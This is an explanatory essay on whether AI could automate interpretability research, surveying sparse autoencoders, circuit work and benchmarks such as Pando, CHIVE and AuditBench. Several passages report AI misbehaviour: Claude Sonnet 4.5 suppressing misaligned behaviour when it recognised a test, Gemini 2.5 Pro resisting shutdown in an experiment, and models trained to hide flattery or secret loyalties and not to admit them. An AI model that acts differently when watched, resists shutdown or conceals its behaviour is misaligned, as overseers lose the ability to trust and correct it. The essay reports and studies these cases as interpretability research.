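# Is Interpretability Among the First Research Fields AI Can Automate?

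## What is interpretability research, and what would automating it mean?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. It is needed because developers design only the training process, which then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. A company can therefore sell a model that writes working software without being able to explain how the model does it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a model as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

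Some researchers think AI could take over interpretability research before most other kinds of research. To see what that would involve, we need to know what interpretability researchers do. One small example introduces most of their work: a unit inside a language model that seems to respond to the colour blue.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, which stay the same whatever the model reads. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular text, and they change from token to token. A *neuron* is one of the network's basic units. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. This output is the neuron's activation, and the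 neuron computes one for each token. A researcher with *white-box access* can read and change the weights and activations, while one with *black-box access* can work only with the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

Suppose a neuron's activation is large whenever the model reads "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this example to explain when a researcher may say that a neuron stands for blue. Besides showing this pattern, the researcher must show that changing the activation pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Such a deliberate change is called an *intervention*. Interventions include *ablation*, which removes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and *steering*, which pushes activations in a chosen direction.

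Many neurons have looked messier than this, responding strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. One neuron might respond to both blue and contract law, for example. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and point out that mixed neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Researchers call what they are looking for a *feature*, meaning a pattern of activity thought to stand for one concept, whether or not it coincides with a single neuron.

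A popular tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write the activations at one place in the model as a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder rewrites h as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

h ≈ ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a candidate feature, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current token. There are usually several times as many patterns as there are numbers in h. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

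‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared term penalises a poor copy of the original activations. The λ term penalises using many features at once, and the size of λ sets the balance between the two. If this works, one of the patterns is active only on blue, even though no single neuron was. But the copies are far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

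A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. When a model completes "On a clear day the sky is" with "blue", the circuit might begin with an attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. The head would move information about "sky" to the last word, "is", where it would activate a feature for blue. That feature would then raise the probability of "blue" as the next word.

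### One study, from question to write-up

A study of the blue unit would have five steps.

The researcher first *chooses a question*, such as how a model keeps track of the colours of objects in a story. The question determines which model she studies, which layers she looks at and what texts she needs.

The next step is *finding components*. She runs many thousands of passages through the model and records the activations. She may also train an autoencoder or download a published one. Then she looks for units that are active on colour words.

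To *propose an explanation*, she reads the passages on which one unit is most active and looks for what they share. If they include "blue sky", "navy blazer" and "sapphire", the obvious explanation is that the unit responds to the colour blue. But it might instead respond either to colours in general, and most strongly to blue, or to expensive clothes and jewellery.

*Testing the explanation* means making predictions from it that could turn out to be wrong. If the unit stands for the colour, it should be active on "azure" and inactive on "feeling blue" in passages she has not used before. If the model relies on the unit, ablating it should damage the completion about the sky but not one about green grass. Researchers can turn both checks into numerical scores.

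The last step is *deciding what the result shows*. A unit that passes every test may still be only one of several places where the model represents blue. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a single direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways too. The researcher also has to judge whether her result is about colour, about this one model or about her method.

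The three middle steps correspond to what Sharkey and colleagues call decomposition, description and validation. They present these steps as a cycle. When a test fails, the researcher revises the explanation or how she divided up the network, and tries again.

Real projects are less orderly at the start and the end. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes one supervised by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. They stumbled on features whose activity depended on whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text. They proposed that the model has an internal representation of which names it recognises, and tested this by steering. Pushing the features one way made the model invent answers where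 it would have said "I don't know", and pushing them the other way made it say "I don't know" to simple questions. Nanda's team later judged that the work mattered more as evidence that autoencoders are good at producing unexpected findings than for what it revealed about hallucination. That judgement about what the study showed could not have been settled by any measurement in the project. In another project the paper describes, led by Christina Lu, the researchers started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal before they arrived at a measurable task.

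### Three levels of automation

AI can take part in a study like this at three levels. With *assistance*, a person runs the study and AI helps, for example by writing the plotting code or suggesting a rival explanation. With *step automation*, AI does one step unaided. For example, a language model might read the top passages for each of a million features and label each feature. With *whole-study automation*, AI chooses the question, finds the components, proposes and tests the explanation, and decides what the results show, while people at most set a general direction and read the outcome.

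Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, draws a similar line between "pipeline automation", where AI carries out a procedure that people designed, and "research automation", where AI takes over the research itself, including coming up with ideas. His examples of pipeline automation in interpretability include labelling features, assembling them into circuits by a set procedure, and checking the labels for false positives and false negatives. Once people have solved the hard conceptual problem, the remaining work is repetitive. He describes research automation in stages, from AI helping with basic research tasks, to AI completing well-defined 30-minute projects, to AI carrying out loosely defined projects of several months with ideas as good as a top researcher's. Interpretability has work at every stage. Trying out variants of an autoencoder is easy to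 automate, while inventing and comparing new ways of labelling features is harder. He expected a wholly new approach to interpretability to be significantly harder to automate than the typical project in capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more capable.

AI could automate part of every step in a study and still leave people to choose the question and decide what the answer means. In the division of labour that Barez and colleagues propose, AI does most of the work. It extracts candidate features and circuits, ranks them, explains them, runs the checks and drafts the report. People define the scope, adjust the priorities, audit a sample of the explanations, look into failures and interpret the results.

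The claim that interpretability is among the first fields AI can automate is most interesting when it means automating whole studies. AI assistance is available to anyone who writes code, and interpretability researchers were automating individual steps by 2023, when they used language models to write explanations of neurons. Still, AI that did only the laborious steps could speed up the field a great deal.

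### Soon, or sooner than other fields?

AI might soon be able to run interpretability studies (the absolute claim), and it might be able to do so before it can do most other research (the ordinal claim). An AI system that completes a good interpretability study supports the absolute claim, but it supports the ordinal claim only if similar systems do worse in other fields. Interpretability could also be the first field AI automates even if progress is very slow in every field. Since the question here is about order, a fact that helps every field equally, such as AI's skill at programming, doesn't support the ordinal claim.

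Whether interpretability is among the first fields to be automated also depends on which fields it is compared with. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner (2026) ranks ten areas of AI research by how readily AI could speed them up tenfold, without forecasting dates. Interpretability comes seventh. A forum post of May 2026, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks ten fields by how soon AI will run the entire research process with few or no people involved, and places interpretability second. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the forum post covers only safety fields, while half of Wehner's list is capabilities research, most of which he places ahead of interpretability. Among his five safety areas, interpretability is third. Neither ranking is strong evidence. Wehner spent about a week on his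 and averaged his own scores with those of three chatbots, and the forum post's ranking is, in its author's words, "rough and hand-wavy".

One reader of the May 2026 post argued that AI will automate all the safety fields at the same time, once models gain a general ability to do exploratory research. In this reader's view, models already have the technical knowledge that each field requires. The author replied that AI will acquire some research skills, such as implementing and reviewing, before others, so fields that rely mostly on those skills will be automated first. The two disagree about whether the hardest part of a study is the same in every field. If it is, interpretability could be nearly ready for automation without being ahead of the other safety fields.

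### Two aims for the field

Interpretability researchers also disagree about what they are trying to produce. Some want a full account of how a network works (*ambitious* interpretability), while others want tools that help with a measurable safety problem, no matter how partial the understanding behind them (*pragmatic* interpretability).

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had moved from the ambitious aim to the pragmatic one. They were disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, including their own. The copying errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away, and networks often compensate for a component that a researcher removes, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. The team now picks a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks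 progress towards that goal.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour then returned at a rate of roughly 8%. Nobody had worked out how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite years of work across the field.

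Leo Gao (2025) replied with a defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working. He also sees progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (an attention head in the 2022 study has 64 channels), though in models it trained to be easy to interpret. Gao wants the field to judge explanations by whether they can replace parts of the model without making it perform worse. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A commenter objected that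 full human understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. This is also a problem for automation, because an AI system can't be graded on reaching a goal that nobody can define.

How automatable interpretability looks depends a good deal on the aim of the research. A proxy task gives an AI system a number to improve, and the system can try thousands of variations. Someone still has to choose the task and notice when it stops tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, they found the cause, a confusion between two instructions,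 by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. Such work doesn't benefit from white-box access, which is supposed to be one of the things that set interpretability apart.

Achieving the ambitious aim would take a huge amount of repetitive work, and another commenter on Gao's post gives the possibility of automating that work as one reason the project might succeed in time. But it would also require developing new concepts, the kind of work Hobbhahn expected to be hardest to automate.

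The same difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two rankings. The May 2026 post gives interpretability five out of five for the quality of its feedback. That score is based mainly on steering, where a researcher can see the effect in the model's output. The post adds that novel methods will probably still need human insight. Wehner scores the field as a whole and gives it 3.9 out of 10.

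## Why might interpretability be automated early?

The case for early automation grew out of a broader plan to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write and score a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but the researchers expected them to improve as AI did. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they described the work as part of automating alignment research. They wanted models to eventually form and test hypotheses of any kind, "just as an interpretability researcher would".

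Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then help align much more capable systems. The plan included automated interpretability as a safety check that would search a model's internals for problems.

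Jan Leike, who co-led the team, explained the appeal of interpretability in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He compared white-box access to having a perfect scanner for an artificial brain and being free to change any value in it. He also thought the field needed automation, because a good method has to capture the detail of single neurons and still cover an entire model. But he didn't say interpretability would be automated first. He expected general AI progress to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results. He thought his team would have to make a special effort to automate work on bigger questions, such as how to make progress in interpretability.

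Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came closer in the same year to a claim about which fields AI will automate first. In *Success without dignity* he imagines that someone has built safe, roughly human-level AI that can do a lot of safety research. Interpretability, he writes, "looks like a particularly promising area for 'automated research'", because AIs might get through large numbers of analyses quickly and reach a conclusion about how a more sophisticated system thinks. He is comparing fields at a time when capable AI already exists, not predicting that AI will automate interpretability before then. In a footnote he adds that interpretability appeals to him as work for large numbers of "relatively narrow" automated researchers. If narrow systems are enough, interpretability could be automated before AI is good at research in general.

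Researchers at MIT soon had AI agents running experiments on other models and using the results to refine their hypotheses (Gordon, *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, 2024). By November 2025 specialised agents were no longer necessary. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan said that anyone could ask an off-the-shelf coding agent such as Claude Code to find a given circuit in a given model, and it would do so. He called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments run on a computer, researchers can test most findings by intervening on the model, and plenty of software tools already exist. The hard part was now reviewing the agents' work and knowing whether to trust it. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues try to give part of that job to AI as well.

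Jacob Pfau made the most explicit claim about the order of automation in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025). He forecast that AI would take over open-ended interpretability research, including developing new paradigms, between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence. He saw no reason to assume the same schedule for some other parts of alignment research, such as the study of power-seeking or corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), because nobody knows how to verify progress there automatically.

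### The argument in five premises

Together, these statements and a few from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, make an argument with five premises:

1. Researchers have complete access to what they study. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho writes that whatever a model is doing is "right there in the computational graph". Biologists have to make do with imperfect measurements and indirect observations.
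2. Experiments are cheap and fast. They need a model and some computing power, so an AI agent can run one from start to finish by writing code. It never has to wait for cells to grow or for a technician to prepare a sample.
3. Software can score explanations by checking what they predict, so an AI system can find out that it was wrong without asking a person.
4. The work divides into many small tasks. One agent can study one neuron while thousands of others study the rest. Several agents can also work on the same open question. As Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) explains, they tend to try different approaches, and if they all reach the same conclusion, that counts as replication.
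5. A large share of the work is routine engineering. Researchers spend much of their time loading models, recording activations, plotting results and sorting components into categories, and AI is already good at writing the code for this.

The conclusion is that AI will be able to carry out interpretability studies before it can carry out studies in most other fields.

The premises support the conclusion only if interpretability meets them better than the fields it is supposed to precede. Ho compares interpretability with biology, and the first two premises look very strong in that comparison. They look weaker next to mathematics, where researchers can also inspect everything they study and need no laboratory. Pfau compares interpretability with other alignment research, which leaves open whether it will be automated before capabilities research. OpenAI's point that explanations will improve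 as models do supports the claim that interpretability can be automated, but not that this will happen earlier than in other fields.

### Advantages or links in a chain?

The premises could be separate advantages that each add support for the conclusion, so that if one were false, the case would be weaker but the others would still count. Or the conclusion could depend on all of them together, so that the argument would fail if any one were false.

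Suppose we give two fields invented marks out of ten on each premise. Interpretability gets nine for access, experiments, divisibility and engineering, but only two for scoring, because the available scores often reward wrong explanations. A rival field gets six for everything. If each premise is a separate advantage, we add up the marks, and interpretability leads by 38 to 30. If automation requires all of them, a field is only as ready as its lowest mark, and the rival leads by six to two. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about both fields and still disagree about which one AI will automate first.

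Which reading is right depends partly on how much automation we have in mind. If AI does a share *a* of the work, and does it instantly, then a researcher's output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − a)

Suppose people have to check every explanation by hand, and checking takes a fifth of the time in a typical study. If AI does everything else, *a* is 0.8 and output can rise at most fivefold. The four good premises support that gain, which would be huge for the field, but faster experiments or more agents could never push it higher. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which by this formula allows gains of a hundredfold or a thousandfold. At that level, even a little remaining human work greatly limits the gain. And if the goal is for AI to run whole studies unaided, any step that needs a person prevents it.

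Some of these premises matter more than others. Slow experiments, work that is hard to divide, or a shortage of routine coding would delay an AI researcher but not stop it. Access to a model's internals matters more, because nobody can study them or test explanations by intervening on them without it. But the premise that explanations can be scored seems the most likely to fail. An agent that can't tell a right explanation from a wrong one has no basis for deciding what to revise or when to stop.

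The optimists seem to agree that scoring is essential. Pfau writes that his argument "relies crucially" on automatic verification. Tan believes that automation won't advance interpretability unless AI can do some of the evaluation. Goodfire is less sure that automatic scoring works even now. Its researchers point out that an agent writing software can run a test suite and keep working until the tests pass, while research has "no such verifiable reward", so agents have trouble judging whether an experiment is finished and its results are correct. They think experienced researchers make these judgements by intuition. If so, the third premise holds for narrow questions, such as when a neuron is active, but not yet for a whole study.

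### Does theory have to come first?

One early objection came from someone who had tried to automate interpretability at a weekend hackathon. They built a simple system that asked ChatGPT to interpret neurons, and it found meaningful correlations for one or two neurons out of 50. In a forum comment, they concluded that "what concept does neuron X correspond to" was the wrong question, and that the field needed much better theory before it could automate anything. AI might eventually supply the theory too, but the commenter expected that to be harder and further off than automating methods researchers had already settled on.

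This objection would stand even if all five premises were true. An AI system could have perfect access, run cheap experiments and score an explanation for every neuron, and still explain the wrong units. Leike accepted much of this. He told Filan that single neurons were "not quite the right thing to interpret", and that finding a better unit might well be much harder than scaling up the analysis, though the field would need both.

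Later work on circuits fits the objection fairly well. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), researchers have increasingly automated the search for a circuit's components, but explaining what those components do still largely takes human analysis. This may be because the field lacks good concepts for such explanations, or because explaining a circuit is harder than finding one. In the second case, stronger models could automate the explanations too, without new theory.

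### What would an automated field look like?

How much the missing theory matters depends on what the optimists think AI will do, and they have quite different things in mind.

Goodfire and Tan picture many AI agents doing ordinary science with the same tools and concepts that people use. Karnofsky's AIs, which work through large numbers of analyses, fit this picture too. In one test, Goodfire's researchers gave their agent, Scribe, example code for loading a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One of the features it reported was for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Human researchers had already found and published that feature, so the agent could pick out something worth reporting from a very open-ended request, though people had chosen the model and the method.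 Goodfire now sells a research agent for this kind of work, Silico, for $1,000 a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. All five premises help such agents. Good theory helps too, because if people give the agents the wrong units to study, running more agents will produce more doubtful labels.

Pfau expects AI to search for new interpretability methods that score well on a metric. People would write the metric, and the resulting methods might look nothing like today's. This could get around the missing theory, because a method would have to be useful on tasks its inventor hadn't seen, whatever concepts it relied on. Pfau admits that designing the metric might require theoretical progress. His proposal also assumes AI that already matches the research scientists at leading labs on well-defined tasks of about a month. Such AI could presumably do much capabilities research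 as well. He argues that a good metric would make interpretability similar to the problems in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. Interpretability would then be automated before the alignment fields that have no metric, but only at about the same time as capabilities research.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, wants to train specialised models solely to interpret other models. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, contrasts this approach with hand-designed agents that make and test hypotheses. It trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from that model's activations. *Activation Oracles* similarly trains a language model to answer questions about activations in plain English, and finds that performance improves as the training data becomes more varied. This approach depends heavily on complete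 access and cheap experiments, which let researchers produce training examples in bulk. Routine engineering matters little, since the trained model doesn't write code or run studies.

Of the three proposals, this one gives the best reason to expect interpretability to be automated early. A specialised interpreter could become very good at its task while AI remained mediocre at research in general, much as Karnofsky's footnote suggests. But answering questions about a model is only one part of a study, and someone still has to decide what to ask. Research agents could put their questions to a trained interpreter, though Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a model's internals, including activation oracles, don't give interpretability agents a clear advantage.

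## Does access to a model's internals make the research easier?

A neuroscientist studying how a mouse recognises a smell can record only some of its neurons, has limited choice over which ones, and can present only so many smells. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists reasons why his job is easier. He can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as he likes. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons' responses don't weaken with repeated use. A model's weights also give him every connection and its strength, while neuroscientists are still working hard to map the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, and even a complete map wouldn't tell them how strong each connection is.

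Interpretability researchers also have more control over their subject than neuroscientists do. They can change one component of a model, leave everything else alone, and undo the change afterwards. Running the model again on the same text gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so if something else changes after an intervention, the intervention caused it. Because a model can be copied as a file, researchers can alter many copies in different ways, and sceptics can check the results on an identical model, which isn't possible with mice because no two have the same brain.

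This suits an AI researcher, which can perform all of these operations by writing code and gets the results as text and numbers. If it damages the model, it can reload the file.

Interpretability has these advantages over the laboratory sciences but not over mathematics, and some of them don't depend on white-box access. Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it the same question a thousand times with one word changed, so white-box access is valuable only for what it adds to prompting.

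### Looking inside compared with asking

The benefit of access to a model's internals is hard to measure. A tool that reads activations may reveal a model's hidden rule, but it has added nothing if the model would have stated the rule when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark built to remove it.

Researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models decide whether to buy a car, others choose films, and others judge whether a request breaks a policy. Each model is given a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might report a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk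 is above 70. Because the researchers set the rules, they know what a correct explanation would contain.

A third of the models learned to give only their decisions. Another third learned to add a *faithful* explanation, which names the fields they use. The rest learned to add a confident *unfaithful* explanation, which cites fields that play no part in the rule. For example, a model might apply the rule about oversight, logging and risk, but explain its decision by saying that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex.

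The test is to predict a model's decisions on new inputs. An AI agent sees ten inputs and the model's decision on each. It may also get one other kind of information, such as the output of an interpretability tool on those ten inputs, or the text the model produces when the agent starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". GPT-5.1 writes a rule that seems to fit, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 more inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

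| Extra information | Models trained without explanations | Models with faithful explanations | Models with unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
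| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This method measures how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the numbers representing each input word changed slightly, then adds up the results for each field. Relevance patching is a refined version of it. The other methods gave no reliable gain, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour.

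The gain in accuracy understates how much the gradients helped the agent find the right fields, because predicting decisions well also requires the exact thresholds in the rule, which ten examples rarely settle. On a 100-point score for identifying the fields, relevance patching beat the examples alone by almost 17 points in the models trained without explanations. Its lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points with three examples instead of ten, and shrank with more than ten. An AI researcher with its own copy of a model can usually collect as many examples as it wants, except of behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely trigger, so it would often be in the situation where looking inside helps least.

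A simple program that used no internal information did about as well as plain gradients. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree over the ten fields, generated many such trees, and took a vote among those that fitted the ten examples. It scored between 76% and 79% in the three groups. Knowing the form of the explanation helped about as much as seeing the gradients, which fits the earlier objection that the field needs better theory before much of it can be automated.

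### Why most of the tools failed

To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave the fields. A useful method should give a field a high score when the model's rule depends on it. With relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and about 2% or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored.

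When two models differed in whether they used a field, such as the car's colour, relevance patching gave the higher score to the one that used it about 90% of the time, averaged over all ten fields. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance. They could show that a model was representing the car's colour, but every model in the experiment reads the colour, whether or not it affects the decision. Complete access to the activations provides a great deal of information about what a model has read, but most tools don't separate this from what the model uses.

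### An AI agent tries to do better

The researchers then asked Claude Code to improve the agent that makes the predictions. Claude Code ran 78 experiments in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. According to the log that Zhong and colleagues published, people sent it 22 messages during that time, none of which pointed it towards any of the changes that worked.

It switched from plain gradients to relevance patching within the first five minutes. Most of the later improvements made better use of the same scores. For example, it compared cases where the model answered "yes" with cases where it answered "no", wrote a program to propose candidate rules, and showed GPT-5.1 only the four highest-scoring fields. The final version reached 82.7% on the car models used for practice, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, and 80.6% on the film and policy models, compared with 79.2%. Most of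 these gains were within the margin of error, though the improvement in identifying the right fields was more robust.

The agent also tried and discarded more than 45 other ideas, including attention weights and sparse autoencoder features. It could run this long series of experiments with little help, and its improvements carried over to other scenarios. But it found no new source of useful information inside the models, even with complete access to them and a reliable score to guide it. A stronger agent might succeed, though this one already had unusually good conditions.

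### Activation oracles and natural behaviour

Pando's rules are artificial, and tools might do better on behaviour that a model picked up in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Barez and colleagues relied on this study when they remarked that current tools don't clearly help interpretability agents.

In a system called CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short function could return in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

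Each of these experiments can be used to test Claude Opus 4.8, which reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurs. In some runs, Opus can also use a tool up to five times to read the model's activations. The tools are a question-answering activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation. If these tools show why the model behaves as it does, Opus should predict the effects of the edits better with them.

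None of the tools helped. The researchers measured how often Opus gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't; guessing would score 0.5. On Gemma-3-27B, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

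The tools did change the predictions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In one case, the natural-language autoencoder helped show that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code and would repeat it in any context. In another, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. But the descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predicting agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

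The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. The problem was much the same in Pando, where most tools could show that a model represented a field but not whether the field affected the decision.

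Perhaps the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An AI researcher that can guess this well from behaviour alone needs a tool that reveals something less obvious.

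Earlier tests were more encouraging. *Activation Oracles* reported that oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods at auditing (searching a model for hidden or unintended behaviour). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results with 56 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the models' internals. Tools that did use the internals helped mainly with one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Average success with that group rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.

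Karvonen and colleagues think such tools do better on planted behaviour because narrow training often leaves unusual traces. For instance, if a model has a secret word, that word may be active inside the model even in unrelated conversations, so it stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the agent can read without these tools.

### Is the access at fault, or the tools?

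Weak results from today's tools don't show that access is worthless. Zhong and colleagues prove that extra information can never hurt an ideal predictor. Let D be the decisions it has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of a tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on that input. Write Acc* for the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, together with X. Then

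0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the amount of information the tool adds about the decision for someone who already has D, V and X. The left side holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. The right side limits the gain, so if I is 0.01 nats, the tool can add at most about 7 percentage points. If the examples and the explanation already determine the decision, I is zero and no tool can help.

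Real agents aren't ideal, as Gemini's fall to 0.654 shows. When a tool doesn't help, the activations may lack the information, the tool may have failed to extract it, or the agent may have misused it.

In Pando, the tools were part of the problem. Relevance patching and sparse autoencoders were applied to the same models, but only relevance patching identified the fields that mattered. Activation oracles have known weaknesses too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Galke Poech, 2026) reports that four oracles identified a model's secret word in only 17% to 65% of samples. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to report a hidden word after training on the activations of models that were concealing one. An oracle without that training could still recover the word from the activations.

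Agents also fail to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that did well when tested separately didn't help their agent. The agent used them too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or didn't turn its findings into a hypothesis. In Pando, the circuit traces were so long that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read them.

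Neither Pando's main comparison nor the CHIVE test let the agent change the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out because an agent that could intervene would be running something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The rule made sense for their test, but it excludes one of the main uses of white-box access. For example, Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave by subtracting its representation of being in a test, which required changing its activations.

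This defence of access is stronger support for the view that AI will eventually automate interpretability than for the view that it will do so early. If the benefits depend on tools that don't exist yet, someone has to invent them first, and Claude Code's 78 experiments didn't produce one. Human researchers haven't found it easy either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the oracles' training data, how many layers they read and how they receive activations, which made them noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. So far, white-box access has given interpretability researchers far better control over their experiments than biologists have, but not a comparable advantage in finding explanations.

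### Who has the access?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders have only black-box access to them and mostly study open models. In the CHIVE test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the researchers and studied open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B partly because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing software already existed for it.

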